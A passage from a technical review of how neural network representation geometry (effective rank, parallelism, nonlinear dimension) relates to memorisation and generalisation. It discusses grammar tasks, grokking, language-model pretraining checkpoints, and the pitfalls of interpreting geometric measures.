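When individual strings were compared at step 5,000, the networks gave a training string a higher probability than a held-out string only about half the time. The networks had not yet completed one pass through the data, but each sequence of A to E tokens appears in 20 strings, so a typical training sequence had already appeared about 13 times. This repetition had not clearly made training sequences more probable than held-out ones.

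Memorisation came later and depended on network size. The smallest network stayed close to the grammar baseline throughout. In the middle network, the share of training strings assigned a higher probability than a given held-out string rose to about 88%. In the largest network, that share approached 100%, and the loss on held-out strings rose well above the baseline.

Wang and colleagues contrast these results with a proposal that language models memorise until they run out of capacity and only then generalise. The largest network is a particularly clear counterexample because it had the most capacity to memorise and still learned the categories first.

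Even on tasks that produce grokking, some structure can form before memorisation is complete. One of Sivasankar's tasks was to combine permutations of five objects. In 10 of 20 networks, the units came to share a pattern before the network fitted its training set, at step 900. All 20 networks still grokked well after that point.

### Why the order differs from grokking

According to Varma and colleagues, grokking requires a memorising solution that the network learns quickly and a generalising solution that it learns more slowly but that is more efficient, meaning it gives larger output scores for the same weight norm. In the grammars, the generalising solution is also quicker to learn.

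A likely reason is that partial knowledge of a grammar is already useful. Once a network has learned that M tokens precede N tokens, it can narrow the next token from 250 possibilities to 50, which saves log₂ 5 = 2.3 bits. Every M–N pair in the training data is evidence for this rule. In modular addition, knowing only the first number leaves every answer equally likely, so the network gains nothing until it combines both numbers, and a partly learned rule helps much less.

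The amount of repetition also differs. The first grammar has 8,000 training strings, and the networks processed 64 per step, so a full pass took 125 steps. By step 300, the largest network had seen each M–N combination in the training set only two or three times, but each M token nearly a hundred times. Nanda and colleagues' network went through its training pairs around 10,000 times before it generalised. Repetition did eventually lead to memorisation in the grammar networks, which had made about 600 passes by step 76,000.

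The two kinds of task also differ in whether memorisation still helps once a network has learned the rule. A grammar leaves the exact next token open, so the network can keep reducing its training loss by memorising particular strings. Weight decay might have limited this, but Wang and colleagues did not use it. In modular addition, the rule determines every answer, so memorisation adds nothing, and most experiments use weight decay, which favours the more efficient solution.

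This reasoning does not explain why test accuracy collapsed in Prakash and Martin's modular-addition network, where the rule already gave the right answer to every training pair. They attribute the collapse to forgetting, which leaves unexplained how the network still answered every training pair correctly.

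## Language-model pretraining checkpoints

In the experiments so far, the researcher knows the rule behind the data and can hold out combinations that follow it. Nobody can write down such a rule for a trillion words of web text, so researchers test language models on separate benchmarks, and some of the test questions may be in the training data. The model also learns grammar, facts, arithmetic and programming all at once, so a single curve averages over many skills that may be at different stages.

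The amount of repetition also differs. A network that learns modular addition is trained on each pair thousands of times, whereas a language model is trained on most of its text about once. Li, Fan and Zhou (2025) point out in *Grokking in LLM Pretraining?* that a model's loss on a passage may be low before it has been trained on that passage. A low loss therefore doesn't prove that the model has memorised the text.

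Outside researchers also depend on developers to release intermediate checkpoints. The two main suites are OLMo, from the Allen Institute for AI, and Pythia, from the research group EleutherAI. Pythia's models have between 70 million and 12 billion weights and were all trained on the same text in the same order.

Li, Fan and Zhou looked for grokking in ten checkpoints of OLMoE, a 7-billion-weight relative of OLMo. They counted a training passage as memorised once its loss was low and stayed close to its final value. Benchmark scores started to rise steadily only after the model had memorised enough passages in the same field. When they matched groups of mathematics passages with similar test questions, accuracy on the questions rose well after the loss on the passages had settled.

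Part of this delay follows from the method. The study grouped passages by the step at which the loss settled and questions by the step at which the answers became reliably correct, so each group's curve had to change at the step used to define the group. It also focused on passages memorised early, which left more of training for the answers to become correct afterwards. Its internal measure tracks which components of the network process each input, not the geometry of the activations.

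### Three phases

In the study of representation geometry described in the opening section, Melody Li and colleagues passed 15,000 passages of web text through successive checkpoints of Pythia models with 1 to 12 billion weights and OLMo-2 models with 1 and 7 billion. For each passage, they took the last layer's activation vector at the final token, from which the model predicts the next token. They computed the effective rank of these vectors and the exponent α of their spectrum.

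The training loss fell almost steadily, but the geometry went through three phases:

- **Collapse.** The effective rank dropped quickly while the learning rate was still climbing to its full value. At step 1,000, the larger OLMo-2 model produced repetitive text that ignored the context.
- **Expansion.** The rank grew two- to threefold as the variance spread over more directions.
- **Uneven compression.** The rank fell again and α rose. The leading directions kept their variance while others shrank.

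The intermediate layers followed the same sequence, as did Pythia models with fewer than a billion weights. Changing the probe text, the number of passages or their length made little difference. There may be more than three phases, however, because the activations of the larger OLMo-2 model expanded and compressed again late in training.

### Agreement with an n-gram model

To find out what the models learned in each phase, Li and colleagues compared Pythia's predictions with those of an unlimited-length n-gram model. An ordinary n-gram model predicts the next token by counting what followed the last few tokens in the training text. The unlimited version uses the longest run of preceding tokens that occurs in that text. If the text never contains "the capital city of Australia is", the model drops words from the front until it finds a match. If the match is "of Australia is", which occurs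 200 times and is followed by "Canberra" 20 times, then "Canberra" gets a probability of 0.1.

The memorisation score takes three steps:

1. For each question in TriviaQA, a collection of factual questions, compute the probability that the n-gram model gives to the correct answer, multiplying over the answer's tokens.
2. Compute the same probability with the language model.
3. Take the rank correlation between the two lists of probabilities.

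The score depends only on the order in which each model ranks the answers. If the n-gram model gives three answers probabilities of 0.1, 0.02 and 0.001, and the language model gives them 0.6, 0.3 and 0.2, the order is the same and the score is 1.

The score rose during the expansion, peaked near its end, then levelled off or fell slightly. About 72% of the matches used four tokens or fewer, and 1.3% used more than eight. The score therefore measures agreement with short-range word statistics rather than lookup. A model can learn such statistics by averaging over thousands of passages without storing any one of them. It can also store a fact that the training text states in other words. The n-gram model would then give the answer a low probability, and the score could fall.

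### Two benchmarks

Accuracy on SciQ, a set of four-option science questions, improved during both the expansion and the compression. On TriviaQA, where the model must produce the answer itself, accuracy rose sharply at about the time the n-gram score levelled off, so most of the improvement came during compression. Li and colleagues suggest that the model was learning to use long-range context, which these questions need.

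TriviaQA is an odd choice for showing generalisation. A model can't use a general rule to work out who wrote a particular novel, so a higher score mainly means the model can retrieve more facts. Either lookup or organised storage could produce that improvement.

The rise may also look sharp partly because of the scoring. A model that gets each token of a four-token answer right with probability 0.5 produces the whole answer 6% of the time. At 0.8 per token, this increases to 41%. Steady progress on single tokens can therefore look like a jump when the model must produce the whole answer, whereas a multiple-choice test only requires it to prefer the right option.

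Across checkpoints, SciQ accuracy correlated negatively with effective rank in every model for which Li and colleagues report the correlation, with coefficients from −0.62 to −0.89. But accuracy rose in both phases, while the rank rose in one and fell in the other. For example, if accuracy at five checkpoints is 0.4, 0.6, 0.8, 0.85 and 0.9, and the rank is 100, 200, 300, 200 and 100, the correlation is 1 over the first three checkpoints and −1 over the last three. The correlation over a whole run therefore depends on how many checkpoints come from each phase. The very small *p*-values are also misleading, because they assume that the checkpoints are independent when each one develops from the one before. Li and colleagues call their findings primarily correlational.

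### Removing the leading directions

Li and colleagues also tested which directions the models need for SciQ. They either removed the 10 or 50 directions with the most variance or kept only those. The table gives the accuracy for three of the six models.

| Model | All directions | Top 10 removed | Only top 10 kept | Top 50 removed | Only top 50 kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-1B | 0.838 | 0.849 | 0.225 | 0.835 | 0.318 |
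| Pythia-6.9B | 0.896 | 0.893 | 0.202 | 0.906 | 0.327 |
| OLMo-2-7B | 0.970 | 0.966 | 0.155 | 0.970 | 0.308 |

Guessing would give 0.25, so the top 10 directions were useless by themselves, and the models did about as well without them. Li and colleagues conclude that the information lies across the whole spectrum, which they see as a reason to use measures that include every direction, such as effective rank.

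Some of the fall in effective rank during the compression phase may come from variance that doesn't affect SciQ accuracy. Compression favours the leading directions, and SciQ accuracy doesn't depend on the top 10. Growth in those directions alone could lower the rank, as in the earlier example, where one of ten equal directions grew and the others stayed the same. A researcher could check by removing the top 10 directions at every checkpoint and recomputing the rank. If the rest of the spectrum still expands and compresses, the phases involve directions that SciQ accuracy depends on.

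### Why the rank might rise and fall

Li and colleagues reproduced the phases in a toy model, a linear layer followed by a linear classifier. They trained it with cross-entropy, the usual loss for language models, and its classes stood for tokens. The vectors for common classes separated first. The representations then expanded as the model predicted those classes with higher probability. When the rare classes began to separate, the model had no unused directions, so it reused the existing ones, especially the strongest, and the rank fell.

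Compression occurred only when some classes were more common than others and the representation had fewer dimensions than there were classes. If either condition was missing, or the loss was squared error, the rank only grew. Language models meet both conditions, since some tokens are far more common than others and the vocabulary is much larger than the width of a layer.

In the same analysis, each direction grows at a rate proportional to its current strength. This can't produce compression by itself. If strengths of 2 and 1 both grow by 10%, they become 2.2 and 1.1, and their shares stay the same. For the rank to fall, the strongest direction must also grow by a larger percentage than the others.

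The most important assumption for our purposes is that all the inputs are at right angles to each other. Nothing the model learns about one input then carries over to another, so it can only memorise. Li and colleagues make this assumption for simplicity and say that their results don't strictly depend on it. Under this assumption, representations can still expand and then compress even though there is nothing to generalise, so compression in a language model may accompany generalisation without being evidence of it.

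### Later training and the choice of probe text

The effective rank continues to change after pretraining. Li and colleagues followed Tülu 3.1, a model with 8 billion weights, through three later stages. The effective rank rose as the model learned from example answers and then from human preferences, and it fell during reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. On competition mathematics, that last stage made the model more likely to solve a problem at least once in 16 attempts but less likely to solve it at least once in 256, which is consistent with a narrower range of solutions.

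All these curves describe the vectors for one chosen set of texts, and another set may give a different result. *Less is More* fine-tuned RoBERTa on 10,000 examples from a collection of dialogues. Mean local dimension fell by 1.19 standard deviations on held-out dialogues from the same collection, but changed by only 0.10 on Wikipedia articles and 0.08 on Reddit comments. Likewise, a curve computed from general web text might not show a skill that a model learns from a small part of its training data.

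### Nonlinear and linear dimension

Lee, Jiralerspong and colleagues (2024) generated their own probe text in *Geometric Signatures of Compositionality Across a Language Model's Lifetime*, which gave them more control over it. Their main sentences have 17 words and a fixed structure, with 50 options for each variable word. In the freest version they drew every variable word independently, which by their count gives 12 degrees of freedom. In the most constrained version they drew them in fixed blocks of four, which leaves three degrees of freedom. They also shuffled the words within each sentence to destroy its meaning while keeping its vocabulary.

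The nonlinear dimension of each layer's final-token vectors was estimated with TwoNN. The linear dimension is the number of principal components needed to explain 99% of their variance. In trained models, the nonlinear dimension was on the order of 10 and the linear dimension on the order of 1,000.

| Change | Nonlinear dimension | Linear dimension |
|---|---|---|
| Wider layers | Hardly changes | Grows in proportion |
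| More freely combined words | Rises | Rises |
| Shuffled words | Falls sharply | Rises |
| Text that is harder to compress as a file | No clear relation | Rises in most models |

Lee and colleagues then followed Pythia models with 410 million, 1.4 billion and 6.9 billion weights through training. The nonlinear dimension fell sharply just before step 1,000, and benchmark scores began to improve rapidly at about the same time. This timing alone is weak evidence that the geometry reflects language ability. A similar transition occurred with shuffled text and with other measures of dimension, so the drop may be part of the collapse that Li and colleagues observed while the learning rate was rising.

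Comparing texts at the same checkpoint is more informative. Early in training, the freest sentences had a higher nonlinear dimension than the most constrained ones, whether or not their words were shuffled. Around step 1,000, this difference almost disappeared for shuffled text but settled at about 25 for coherent text. Linear dimension showed no such transition. Since the shuffled and coherent texts contained the same words, the model must have become sensitive to word order.

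Lee and colleagues conclude that nonlinear dimension comes to reflect meaning, while linear dimension reflects the surface variety of the text. They also note that shuffled sentences are unlike the training data, which could account for some of the collapse. The nonlinear dimension is also not a literal count of the choices in a sentence, since the two sets of sentences differ by nine degrees of freedom, far fewer than 25.

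The divergence also depends on how one counts linear directions. Lee and colleagues found that the participation ratio was lower than the nonlinear dimension, although a linear dimension should be at least as large. They attribute this to the counted directions explaining only 60–80% of the variance, and they chose not to interpret the result. Their 99% variance cut-off includes many weak directions that a soft count, such as Li and colleagues' effective rank, gives little weight. Lee and colleagues' linear curve and the effective rank could therefore move differently in the same model.

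Generalisation came with lower-dimensional activations in modular addition, but here the activations have a higher dimension for sentences whose words are combined more freely, because the model has to keep more combinations apart. A lookup code would also have a higher dimension for these sentences.

### One relation at a time

A model might already have organised its knowledge of capital cities while still storing each star's name separately. The overall rank could rise or fall with either form of storage, so even a perfect correlation between rank and average accuracy wouldn't show when the model learned a particular fact or how it stored it.

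Merullo, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models*, measured each relation, such as country to capital, separately. For each one, they took eight examples and calculated how small changes in the subject's vector would affect the model's output vector. They averaged the results to get a linear map for the relation, then used it to edit the vectors of other subjects. An edit succeeds if, for example, a model that had said Miles Davis played the trumpet now says he played the guitar. A relation's score is the share of edits that succeed.

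They did this for eight checkpoints of OLMo models with 1 and 7 billion weights, from 41 billion to 2 trillion training tokens. Because OLMo's training data is public, they could also count how often each subject and object had occurred together by each checkpoint. In the larger model, the correlation between these counts and the score was 0.82. More than 90% of edits typically succeeded once the average count for a relation passed about 1,000 in the larger model and about 4,000 in the smaller one.

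These thresholds applied at any stage of pretraining. A common relation could have a nearly perfect linear map at the earliest checkpoint, while a rare one still lacked one at the last checkpoint. Relations become organised at different times, depending on how often their facts occur, and an average over the whole model hides these differences in timing.

Accuracy and linear structure usually rose together. However, the larger model named the right constellation for a star 84% of the time, although only 44% of the edits worked. The stars and their constellations had occurred together only about 21 times on average. Merullo and colleagues leave open whether the model stores these facts by something close to lookup or in an organised form that a single linear map can't capture. For the countries that foods come from, by contrast, 65% of edits worked when accuracy was only 42%, although further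 training closed the gap.

Even a good linear map doesn't show that a model can infer new facts, because Ravfogel and colleagues' networks also had good linear maps for random facts.

### Other training runs and newer models

Kulkarni, Springer and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Geometry, Performance, and Training in Language Models*, checked whether effective rank predicts performance across training runs. They trained 108 small OLMo-style models with different batch sizes, learning rates, weight decay and amounts of training text. They mainly measured the unembedding matrix, which converts the last layer's vector into a score for each token. The best models often had a high effective rank, but among models with 28 million weights and nearly the same loss, it ranged from about 40% to 80% of the maximum.

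The training settings explained much of this variation. Larger batches raised the rank without reliably improving the loss. Stronger weight decay also raised it, although in the studies described earlier weight decay tended to lower the rank of weight matrices. The last layer's representations varied less between models and didn't reliably predict performance either. These comparisons are between runs, so they don't contradict the rise and fall Li and colleagues found within a run, but they mean that no particular rank marks the point at which a language model starts to generalise.

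Results from newer checkpoint suites call for similar caution. Rahimi Noshanagh and Dehghani Amirabad (2026), in *Do Knowledge- and Reasoning-Oriented Benchmarks Induce Stable Representation Signatures in LLMs?*, studied seven checkpoints of OLMo 3 7B and eleven of Apertus 8B. They measured how far apart each model's activations were for knowledge and reasoning questions, relative to the scatter within each group. Accuracy on both kinds of question rose in both models, but the separation in the main stream of activations fell from 0.275 to 0.156 in OLMo 3 and rose from 0.252 to 0.323 in Apertus.

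Effective rank within the groups rose slightly in OLMo 3 and changed little in Apertus. These results aren't a direct test of the three phases, because the study used few checkpoints and short benchmark prompts instead of general text. Each model had only one training run, so the difference between them could come from the data, the training schedule or chance.

In the same study, a classifier could tell from the activations of five finished models, with up to 31 billion weights, whether a question came from a knowledge or a reasoning subject. A classifier that used only the text of the prompt did nearly as well, and the difference was not statistically significant. Any clustering measure on natural text may therefore find separate groups of activations just because the questions use different words.

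None of these studies follows the training of a model with more than 12 billion weights. Li and colleagues stopped there because their computing power was limited, and studying larger models would also require public checkpoints. No published test appears to cover a frontier-scale model, so it is unknown whether the three phases occur at that size.

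## When the geometry and the behaviour disagree

When geometry and accuracy disagree in a language model, the cause may be the benchmark, the probe text or a rule that nobody has identified. We can rule out these causes in the four-item example because we know the relation, the code and the readout. Even there, one small change makes the measures fail to detect a relation that the network uses, and another makes them detect a relation that it does not use.

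### A missed relation and a false alarm

We can add to each corner of the square a private vector of length 6, at right angles to the square and to the other private vectors. Ax changes from (−1, −1) to (−1, −1, 6, 0, 0, 0), Bx changes from (1, −1) to (1, −1, 0, 6, 0, 0), and so on. A readout that uses only the first two coordinates works exactly as before, so if we fit it on the x items, it classifies both y items correctly.

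By these measures, the geometry now looks close to a lookup. After centring, the items vary in three directions with variances in the ratio 40 : 40 : 36, so the effective rank rises from 2 to about 3.0. The shifts from A to B are (2, 0, −6, 6, 0, 0) and (2, 0, 0, 0, −6, 6). The cosine between them is 4/76, so the parallelism score falls from 1 to 0.05. The square is intact, but it accounts for only 7% of the variance.

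Cross-condition generalisation works better, though it is sensitive to noise. A readout fitted on the x items with all six coordinates gives Ay and By scores of −0.05 and +0.05. The signs are right, so the accuracy is 100%, but noise with a standard deviation of 0.5 in each coordinate of the y items would reduce it to 68%. With the same noise, the two-coordinate readout would still be 98% accurate.

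We can expose this error by checking the next layer's weights. Here they are zero for the private coordinates, and if we discard whatever the next layer doesn't use, the square reappears. This is harder in a nonlinear network, where the directions the next layer uses can differ between inputs.

For the false alarm, keep the plain square and change what follows it. Suppose the next layer has one unit for each corner **c**, and each unit computes

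max(0, **c**·**v** − 1)

for an input vector **v**. A corner has a dot product of 2 with itself, 0 with its two neighbours and −2 with the opposite corner. Each unit therefore outputs 1 for its own corner and 0 for the others, which turns the square back into the lookup code. A readout fitted on the x items then gives both y items a score of 0.

| Code | Effective rank | Parallelism score | Cosine gap by letter | Works in the new context? |
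|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lookup code | 3 | 0 | 0 | No |
| Square | 2 | 1 | 0.5 | Yes |
| Square with private vectors | 3.0 | 0.05 | 0.03 | Yes, with the two-coordinate readout |
| Square followed by one unit per corner | 2 | 1 | 0.5 | No |

Repeating the measurements one layer later reveals the false alarm here. That may not be enough in a transformer, because each layer adds its output to a running vector, so the square could stay visible in every later layer even if only the keys affected the answer.

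### High variance does not mean importance

Most geometric measures give more weight to directions with more variance. In *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024) tested whether variance reflects importance. They trained networks to report several features of each input through separate outputs, so that every feature mattered equally. In the simplest experiment, a small network received 32 binary inputs. The easy feature was the value of one input, and the hard feature was whether the sum of four others was odd.

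The network reached perfect test accuracy on both features, but the easy one accounted for far more of the variance in the last hidden layer. When Lampinen and colleagues kept only the top two principal components, accuracy stayed perfect on the easy feature but fell to chance on the hard one. The hard feature needed at least four components.

The variance of the easy feature kept growing long after the network had learned that feature, and it grew fastest while accuracy on the hard feature was improving. This timing is a particular problem when comparing checkpoints, because a plot of this variance alone would suggest that the network was still learning the easy feature.

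Part of the bias comes from learning order. Training on the hard feature first narrowed the gap without closing it. Features that were common in the data also took up more variance than rare ones. But no single correction would work for every network. Image classifiers without residual connections (which carry a layer's input past it unchanged) mostly represented an object's colour, the easiest feature to learn, while classifiers with those connections mostly represented its shape, the hardest.

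Measures that compare whole networks have the same weakness. Representational similarity analysis computes the distance between a network's activations for every pair of inputs, then correlates these distances across two networks. By this measure, two networks that both computed hard features were less similar to each other than either was to a network that computed only easy features.

To check that the low-variance directions mattered, Lampinen and colleagues moved the activations along each feature's direction. This flipped the network's answer for that feature on every test input and left the other answer unchanged unless the move was extremely large. The hard feature needed a smaller move because it accounted for less of the variance.

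### What a two-dimensional plot can hide or invent

A plot of the top two components would have hidden the hard feature completely. Lampinen and colleagues had somewhat better results with t-SNE, a plotting method designed to keep near neighbours together, but the hard feature was still difficult to find when there were more easy features.

Plots can also show a relation that isn't there. The four centred vectors of the lookup code form a regular tetrahedron, which looks like a square from some directions. Projecting them onto (−1, 1, −1, 1)/2 and (−1, −1, 1, 1)/2 gives the relational code at half its size, with Ax at (−½, −½), Bx at (½, −½), Ay at (−½, ½) and By at (½, ½).

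Principal component analysis could produce exactly this plot, because the lookup code has equal variance in all three directions and slight noise would determine which two are plotted. The problem is visible in the variances, since the omitted third direction has as much variance as either of the others. A repeat with different noise would probably show the tetrahedron from another angle. UMAP plots can mislead in a different way, by showing purely local similarity as a ring, as described in the section on graphs.

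### Simplifications that fail on new data

Running the network with only the structure that a plot shows is a stricter check than looking at the plot. If the answers stay the same, that structure seems to explain the behaviour. But Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2023) found in *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models* that the result can depend on the test inputs.

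Friedman and colleagues trained two-layer transformers to name the right closing bracket in strings of nested brackets of 20 types. Attention compares two sets of vectors, queries and keys, to decide which earlier tokens to use. In the second layer, they reduced these vectors to their leading directions. Four directions were enough to reproduce nearly all the full network's predictions on bracket patterns that had occurred in training. On new patterns, the full network was still almost perfect, but the simplified one often gave different answers.

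With eight directions, the simplified network did poorly where the full network often succeeded, at nesting depths of 11 and 12, just beyond the training maximum of 10. The leading directions captured coarse features, such as whether the depth was odd or even, but missed finer ones that the network needed for unfamiliar strings. A researcher who trusted the simplified version would have underestimated how well the full network generalises.

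The error can also be in the opposite direction. When each position could attend to only one earlier token, the network did slightly better than the original on deeply nested strings.

Friedman and colleagues found a similar gap in networks trained on Java code and tested on other programming languages. The gap was larger for closing brackets and for names that had already appeared in the function. Simplifying one attention head reduced agreement with the original network to 75% on repeated names in Java, and to as little as 61% in the other languages. Java functions with deeper nesting showed no clear gap, perhaps because ordinary code contains other clues about which bracket comes next.

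A possible fix is to choose the leading directions using some of the unfamiliar inputs. Friedman and colleagues expect this to help in some cases, but the simplification could still drop a feature with little variance. For modular addition or chains of facts, any simplified network therefore needs its own test on held-out combinations.

### Looking for the wrong relation

A measure can also fail because the researcher grouped the inputs by the wrong variable. Zhou (2026), in *The Geometry of Contextual Relations*, gave language models short lists of facts, such as "Alice eats the apple. Bob eats the pear.", followed by a question about one of the people. The natural guess is that the model's activations after the question depend on which person it is about.

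Zhou averaged the activations for each person in some lists and tested how well these averages predicted the activations in new lists. The per-person averages explained none of the variance between questions. Averages based on the fact's position in the list explained 66% in Qwen2.5-7B, 29% in Gemma-3-4B and 49% in Llama-3.1-8B.

A further test separated the order of the facts from the order of the names. In "Alice and Bob eat the apple. Carol eats the pear," Carol is the third name but belongs to the second fact. In each model, the activations were closer to the average for the fact's position than to the average for the name's position in at least 96% of such cases.

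The right grouping can change during training. In early checkpoints of OLMo-2-7B, the activations were organised as if by person. By 42 billion training tokens, they were organised by the order of the facts instead, and only later did the model begin to answer reliably. A clustering score based on people would presumably have fallen during the switch, and a researcher might have concluded that the model was losing its structure.

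### Structure that training did not create

Some relational structure exists before any learning. Suppose the letter and the context are separate tokens with random embeddings, and an untrained layer simply adds them. The four items become

E_A + E_x, E_B + E_x, E_A + E_y and E_B + E_y.

Changing A to B shifts the activations by E_B − E_A in both contexts, so the parallelism score is 1 and a linear readout transfers perfectly, even though the network has learned nothing. The relation comes from the way we split the inputs into tokens.

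Individual features can also be readable before training. In the experiment with 32 binary inputs, Lampinen and colleagues could read the easy feature from the last hidden layer of an untrained network with at least 98% accuracy.

Geometry can also come from the statistics of the training data. Zhou cites several accounts that derive the geometry of word meanings from how often words occur together. If each month's name tends to appear near those of the months before and after it, vectors built from co-occurrence counts alone would place the months in a ring. A ring in a language model would then show that the model had learned these counts, but not that it could work out which month comes five months after October.

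The remedy is to compute the same measure on an untrained network and on vectors built from the co-occurrence counts, and to attribute only the difference to training. This comparison shows where the structure came from, but not whether the network uses it. The clusters that Noroozizadeh and colleagues found after training on edges alone also came from co-occurrence, yet they allowed the network to learn routes to unseen leaves.

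Subtracting a baseline can also hide a real change. In the example with added embeddings, training could leave the vectors unchanged and adjust only the readout. The network would then start to use the relation while every geometric curve stayed flat.

Zeng and Wang partly answer the objection that such geometry comes from the input. In their task with hidden reversals, the context geometry became more parallel and easier to generalise during each session, mainly in the higher layers. The vocabulary stays the same throughout, so the tokens alone can't explain the change, but the prompt gets longer, which could have its own effects. Zeng and Wang also repeated their measurements after equalising the lengths of the vectors and after removing the features that responded most strongly to a single variable.

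### Similar circles, different algorithms

Even when a network uses geometry that it learned in training, the geometry may not show how the network uses it. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained two kinds of one-layer transformer on addition modulo 59, one with ordinary attention and one with fixed attention, which adds the two embeddings without comparing them. Both kinds placed the numbers on circles.

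The network with ordinary attention used the method Nanda and colleagues had described, which adds the two angles by multiplying sines and cosines. Zhong and colleagues call this the Clock. The other network used a method they call the Pizza, which takes the midpoint of the two embeddings and computes the answer from its direction.

On the twelve-hour clock used earlier, 1 + 5, 2 + 4 and 7 + 11 all equal 6, and the midpoints of all three pairs lie on the line from 3 o'clock to 9 o'clock. Each possible answer has its own line through the centre, so the network only has to find the line nearest the midpoint.

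The method fails for numbers on opposite sides of the circle. The midpoint of 1 and 7 is the centre, and so is the midpoint of 2 and 8, although the answers are 8 and 10. This weakness makes it possible to distinguish the two algorithms from their output scores. With *w* = 2π*k*/*p* as before, they give an answer *c* the scores

Clock: cos(*w*(*a* + *b* − *c*)),

Pizza: |cos(*w*(*a* − *b*)/2)| × cos(*w*(*a* + *b* − *c*)).

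The extra factor is the distance of the midpoint from the centre. It is 0.5 for 1 and 5, 0.87 for 2 and 4, and 0 for opposite numbers.

Zhong and colleagues measured how much the score of the correct answer depends on the difference *a* − *b*. They computed the spread of the scores among pairs with the same difference, averaged it over all differences and divided by the spread among all pairs. A low value means that the score depends mainly on the difference, as it does in the Pizza algorithm. The value was 0.17 for the network with fixed attention and 0.85 for the one with ordinary attention. They also compared how the score responds to small changes in each of the two embeddings. The responses were 99% similar with fixed attention and 33% similar with ordinary attention.

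*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) replies that the two kinds of network differ only in the details. In both, a unit tuned to one frequency responds to a set of roughly evenly spaced numbers. For frequency 15 and *p* = 59, the spacing is about 4, so a unit that responds strongly to *a* also responds to *a* + 4 and *a* − 4. Each frequency narrows the answer to such a set, and several frequencies together leave one candidate. The paper describes this as an approximate form of the Chinese remainder theorem, which identifies a number from its remainders after several divisions.

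This reply largely succeeds for our purposes. Both algorithms apply one relation to all pairs, so taking the circles as evidence of relational structure would have been right for both networks. It would be a mistake, though, to infer from the circles that a network uses the Clock algorithm.

The same experiment contains a more serious false alarm, because the Pizza network had three further circles in its embeddings that it hardly used. The three main circles alone gave 99.7% accuracy, while the other three alone gave 16.7%. Zhong and colleagues suspect that the extra circles formed early in training to handle opposite numbers, and that weight decay later removed most of their influence. If so, the circles were useful at an earlier checkpoint and remained in the embeddings after the network had mostly stopped using them.

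### Formed in context but hardly used

Language models also form geometric structure in their activations while reading a prompt, without any change to their weights. Lepori, Linzen and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context*, asked whether the models can use this structure. They call a representation deployable if it plays a causal role in the response, and inert if it can be read from the activations but plays no such role.

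In one experiment, the squares of a grid were assigned unrelated words, and the model's input was a long random walk on the grid, so each word was a neighbour of the one before. As the walk got longer, the activations for the words came to resemble the grid. In a second version, the words lay along a line and the input consisted of pairs of neighbours. Lepori and colleagues tested three Gemma 3 models, with 4 to 27 billion weights, and OLMo-2-13B.

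The models reliably continued the walk with a valid neighbour when it was part of their own response, but struggled when it was in the user's message, so that a few formatting tokens came before the answer. The geometry was about as good in the second case as in the first, and if anything slightly better. Making the walk longer didn't solve the problem.

In another task, which required more than continuing the walk, the prompt gave several examples of a rule, such as moving two squares down, and the model had to apply it to a new word. Accuracy reached only about 40% on a 4-by-4 grid and was mostly lower elsewhere. Some models exceeded 75% on the small grid when the prompt listed the coordinates of every word, so the rule itself was not the main obstacle.

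When the same words appeared in the examples of the rule, their activations matched the grid less well than they had during the walk. Part of the failure may therefore be that the model didn't carry the geometry over to the examples, where it was needed. Measuring at that later position would have revealed this. The weaker geometry in the examples would not explain the formatting-token experiment, unless the geometry also faded just before the answer.

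Lepori and colleagues also tested closed reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps. These models had some success but were still unreliable. Newer models may do better.

*Context Is King* (2026) shows that models do use some of the geometry they form in context. It set up conflicts between relations stored in the weights and relations given in the prompt. When it patched activations from one run into another, the answers followed the structure set by the prompt.

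Zhou took the average change in activations between a question about the first fact in a list and a question about the second, then added it to the activations for a new list. Across all pairs of positions in lists of four facts, adding the corresponding change produced the intended answer in 84.1% of cases for Qwen, but only 53.9% for Gemma and 36.2% for Llama. Random vectors of the same length produced it in at most 0.01% of cases.

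The change worked less often in Llama than in Gemma, even though the order of the facts explained more of the variance in Llama (49% against 29%). So even when a model uses a structure, stronger geometry doesn't necessarily mean a larger effect on the answers.

The results may differ from those of Lepori and colleagues because the tasks differ. A model has plenty of practice at answering questions about stated facts but rarely has to apply a new rule to an invented grid. Whether the geometry affects behaviour therefore depends on the task as well as the model, and the model could use the same grid when it only had to continue the walk.

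### The same function with different geometry

Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025), in *Not all solutions are created equal*, show mathematically that in a simple class of networks, not every way of solving a task has a characteristic geometry. The cases so far are compatible with each way having one that we haven't measured well enough.

A two-layer linear network computes **y** = **W**₂**W**₁**x**, and its hidden representation is **W**₁**x**. For any invertible matrix **Q**, replacing **W**₁ with **QW**₁ and **W**₂ with **W**₂**Q**⁻¹ changes the hidden representation to **QW**₁**x** but leaves every output unchanged, because **Q** and its inverse cancel.

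On the square, we could multiply the first coordinate by 10 and divide its readout weight by 10. The answers would stay the same for all inputs, including new ones, but the effective rank would fall from 2 to 1.06. On a training curve, this drop would look like compression.

Much larger changes to the geometry than stretching are possible. Braun and colleagues arranged a network's hidden representations in the shape of an elephant without changing what the network computed. They also arranged the activations of a nonlinear network trained on handwritten digits to look like two elephants, without changing the labels it predicted on the training set.

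One of their exact transformations adds hidden units with arbitrary inputs and no effect on the output. Our square with private vectors is an example. Adding such units can't change test accuracy, so good generalisation doesn't rule out an arbitrary geometry. In the linear case, resistance to input noise doesn't rule it out either, since this resistance depends only on the product **W**₂**W**₁.

Noise in the weights has a different effect, which gives defenders of geometric measures their best reply. Suppose we add random noise with a standard deviation of 0.2 to every weight of the two-coordinate readout, including the zeros for the private directions. The noise in the score is then proportional to the length of the input vector, which is 1.41 for the plain square and 6.16 for the square with private vectors. Accuracy stays above 99.9% for the plain square but falls to about 79% for the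 square with private vectors.

Braun and colleagues prove that the linear networks least affected by noise in their weights all share one pattern of similarities between inputs, which the training data determines. The networks with the smallest weights also share one pattern, though it is slightly different. Weight decay favours small weights, so ordinary training may avoid most of the arbitrary solutions. This might help explain why the embedding rank in Truong's networks kept falling long after accuracy had risen.

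The reply has two limits. First, Braun and colleagues characterise all possible solutions but do not analyse which of them training reaches. Second, the fixed pattern depends on the training labels, whether or not they follow a rule. If a network with small weights were trained on random labels, those labels would determine its geometry, much like the tight clusters described earlier. Small weights therefore make geometry a better guide to the training task, but the network may still only be able to memorise that task.

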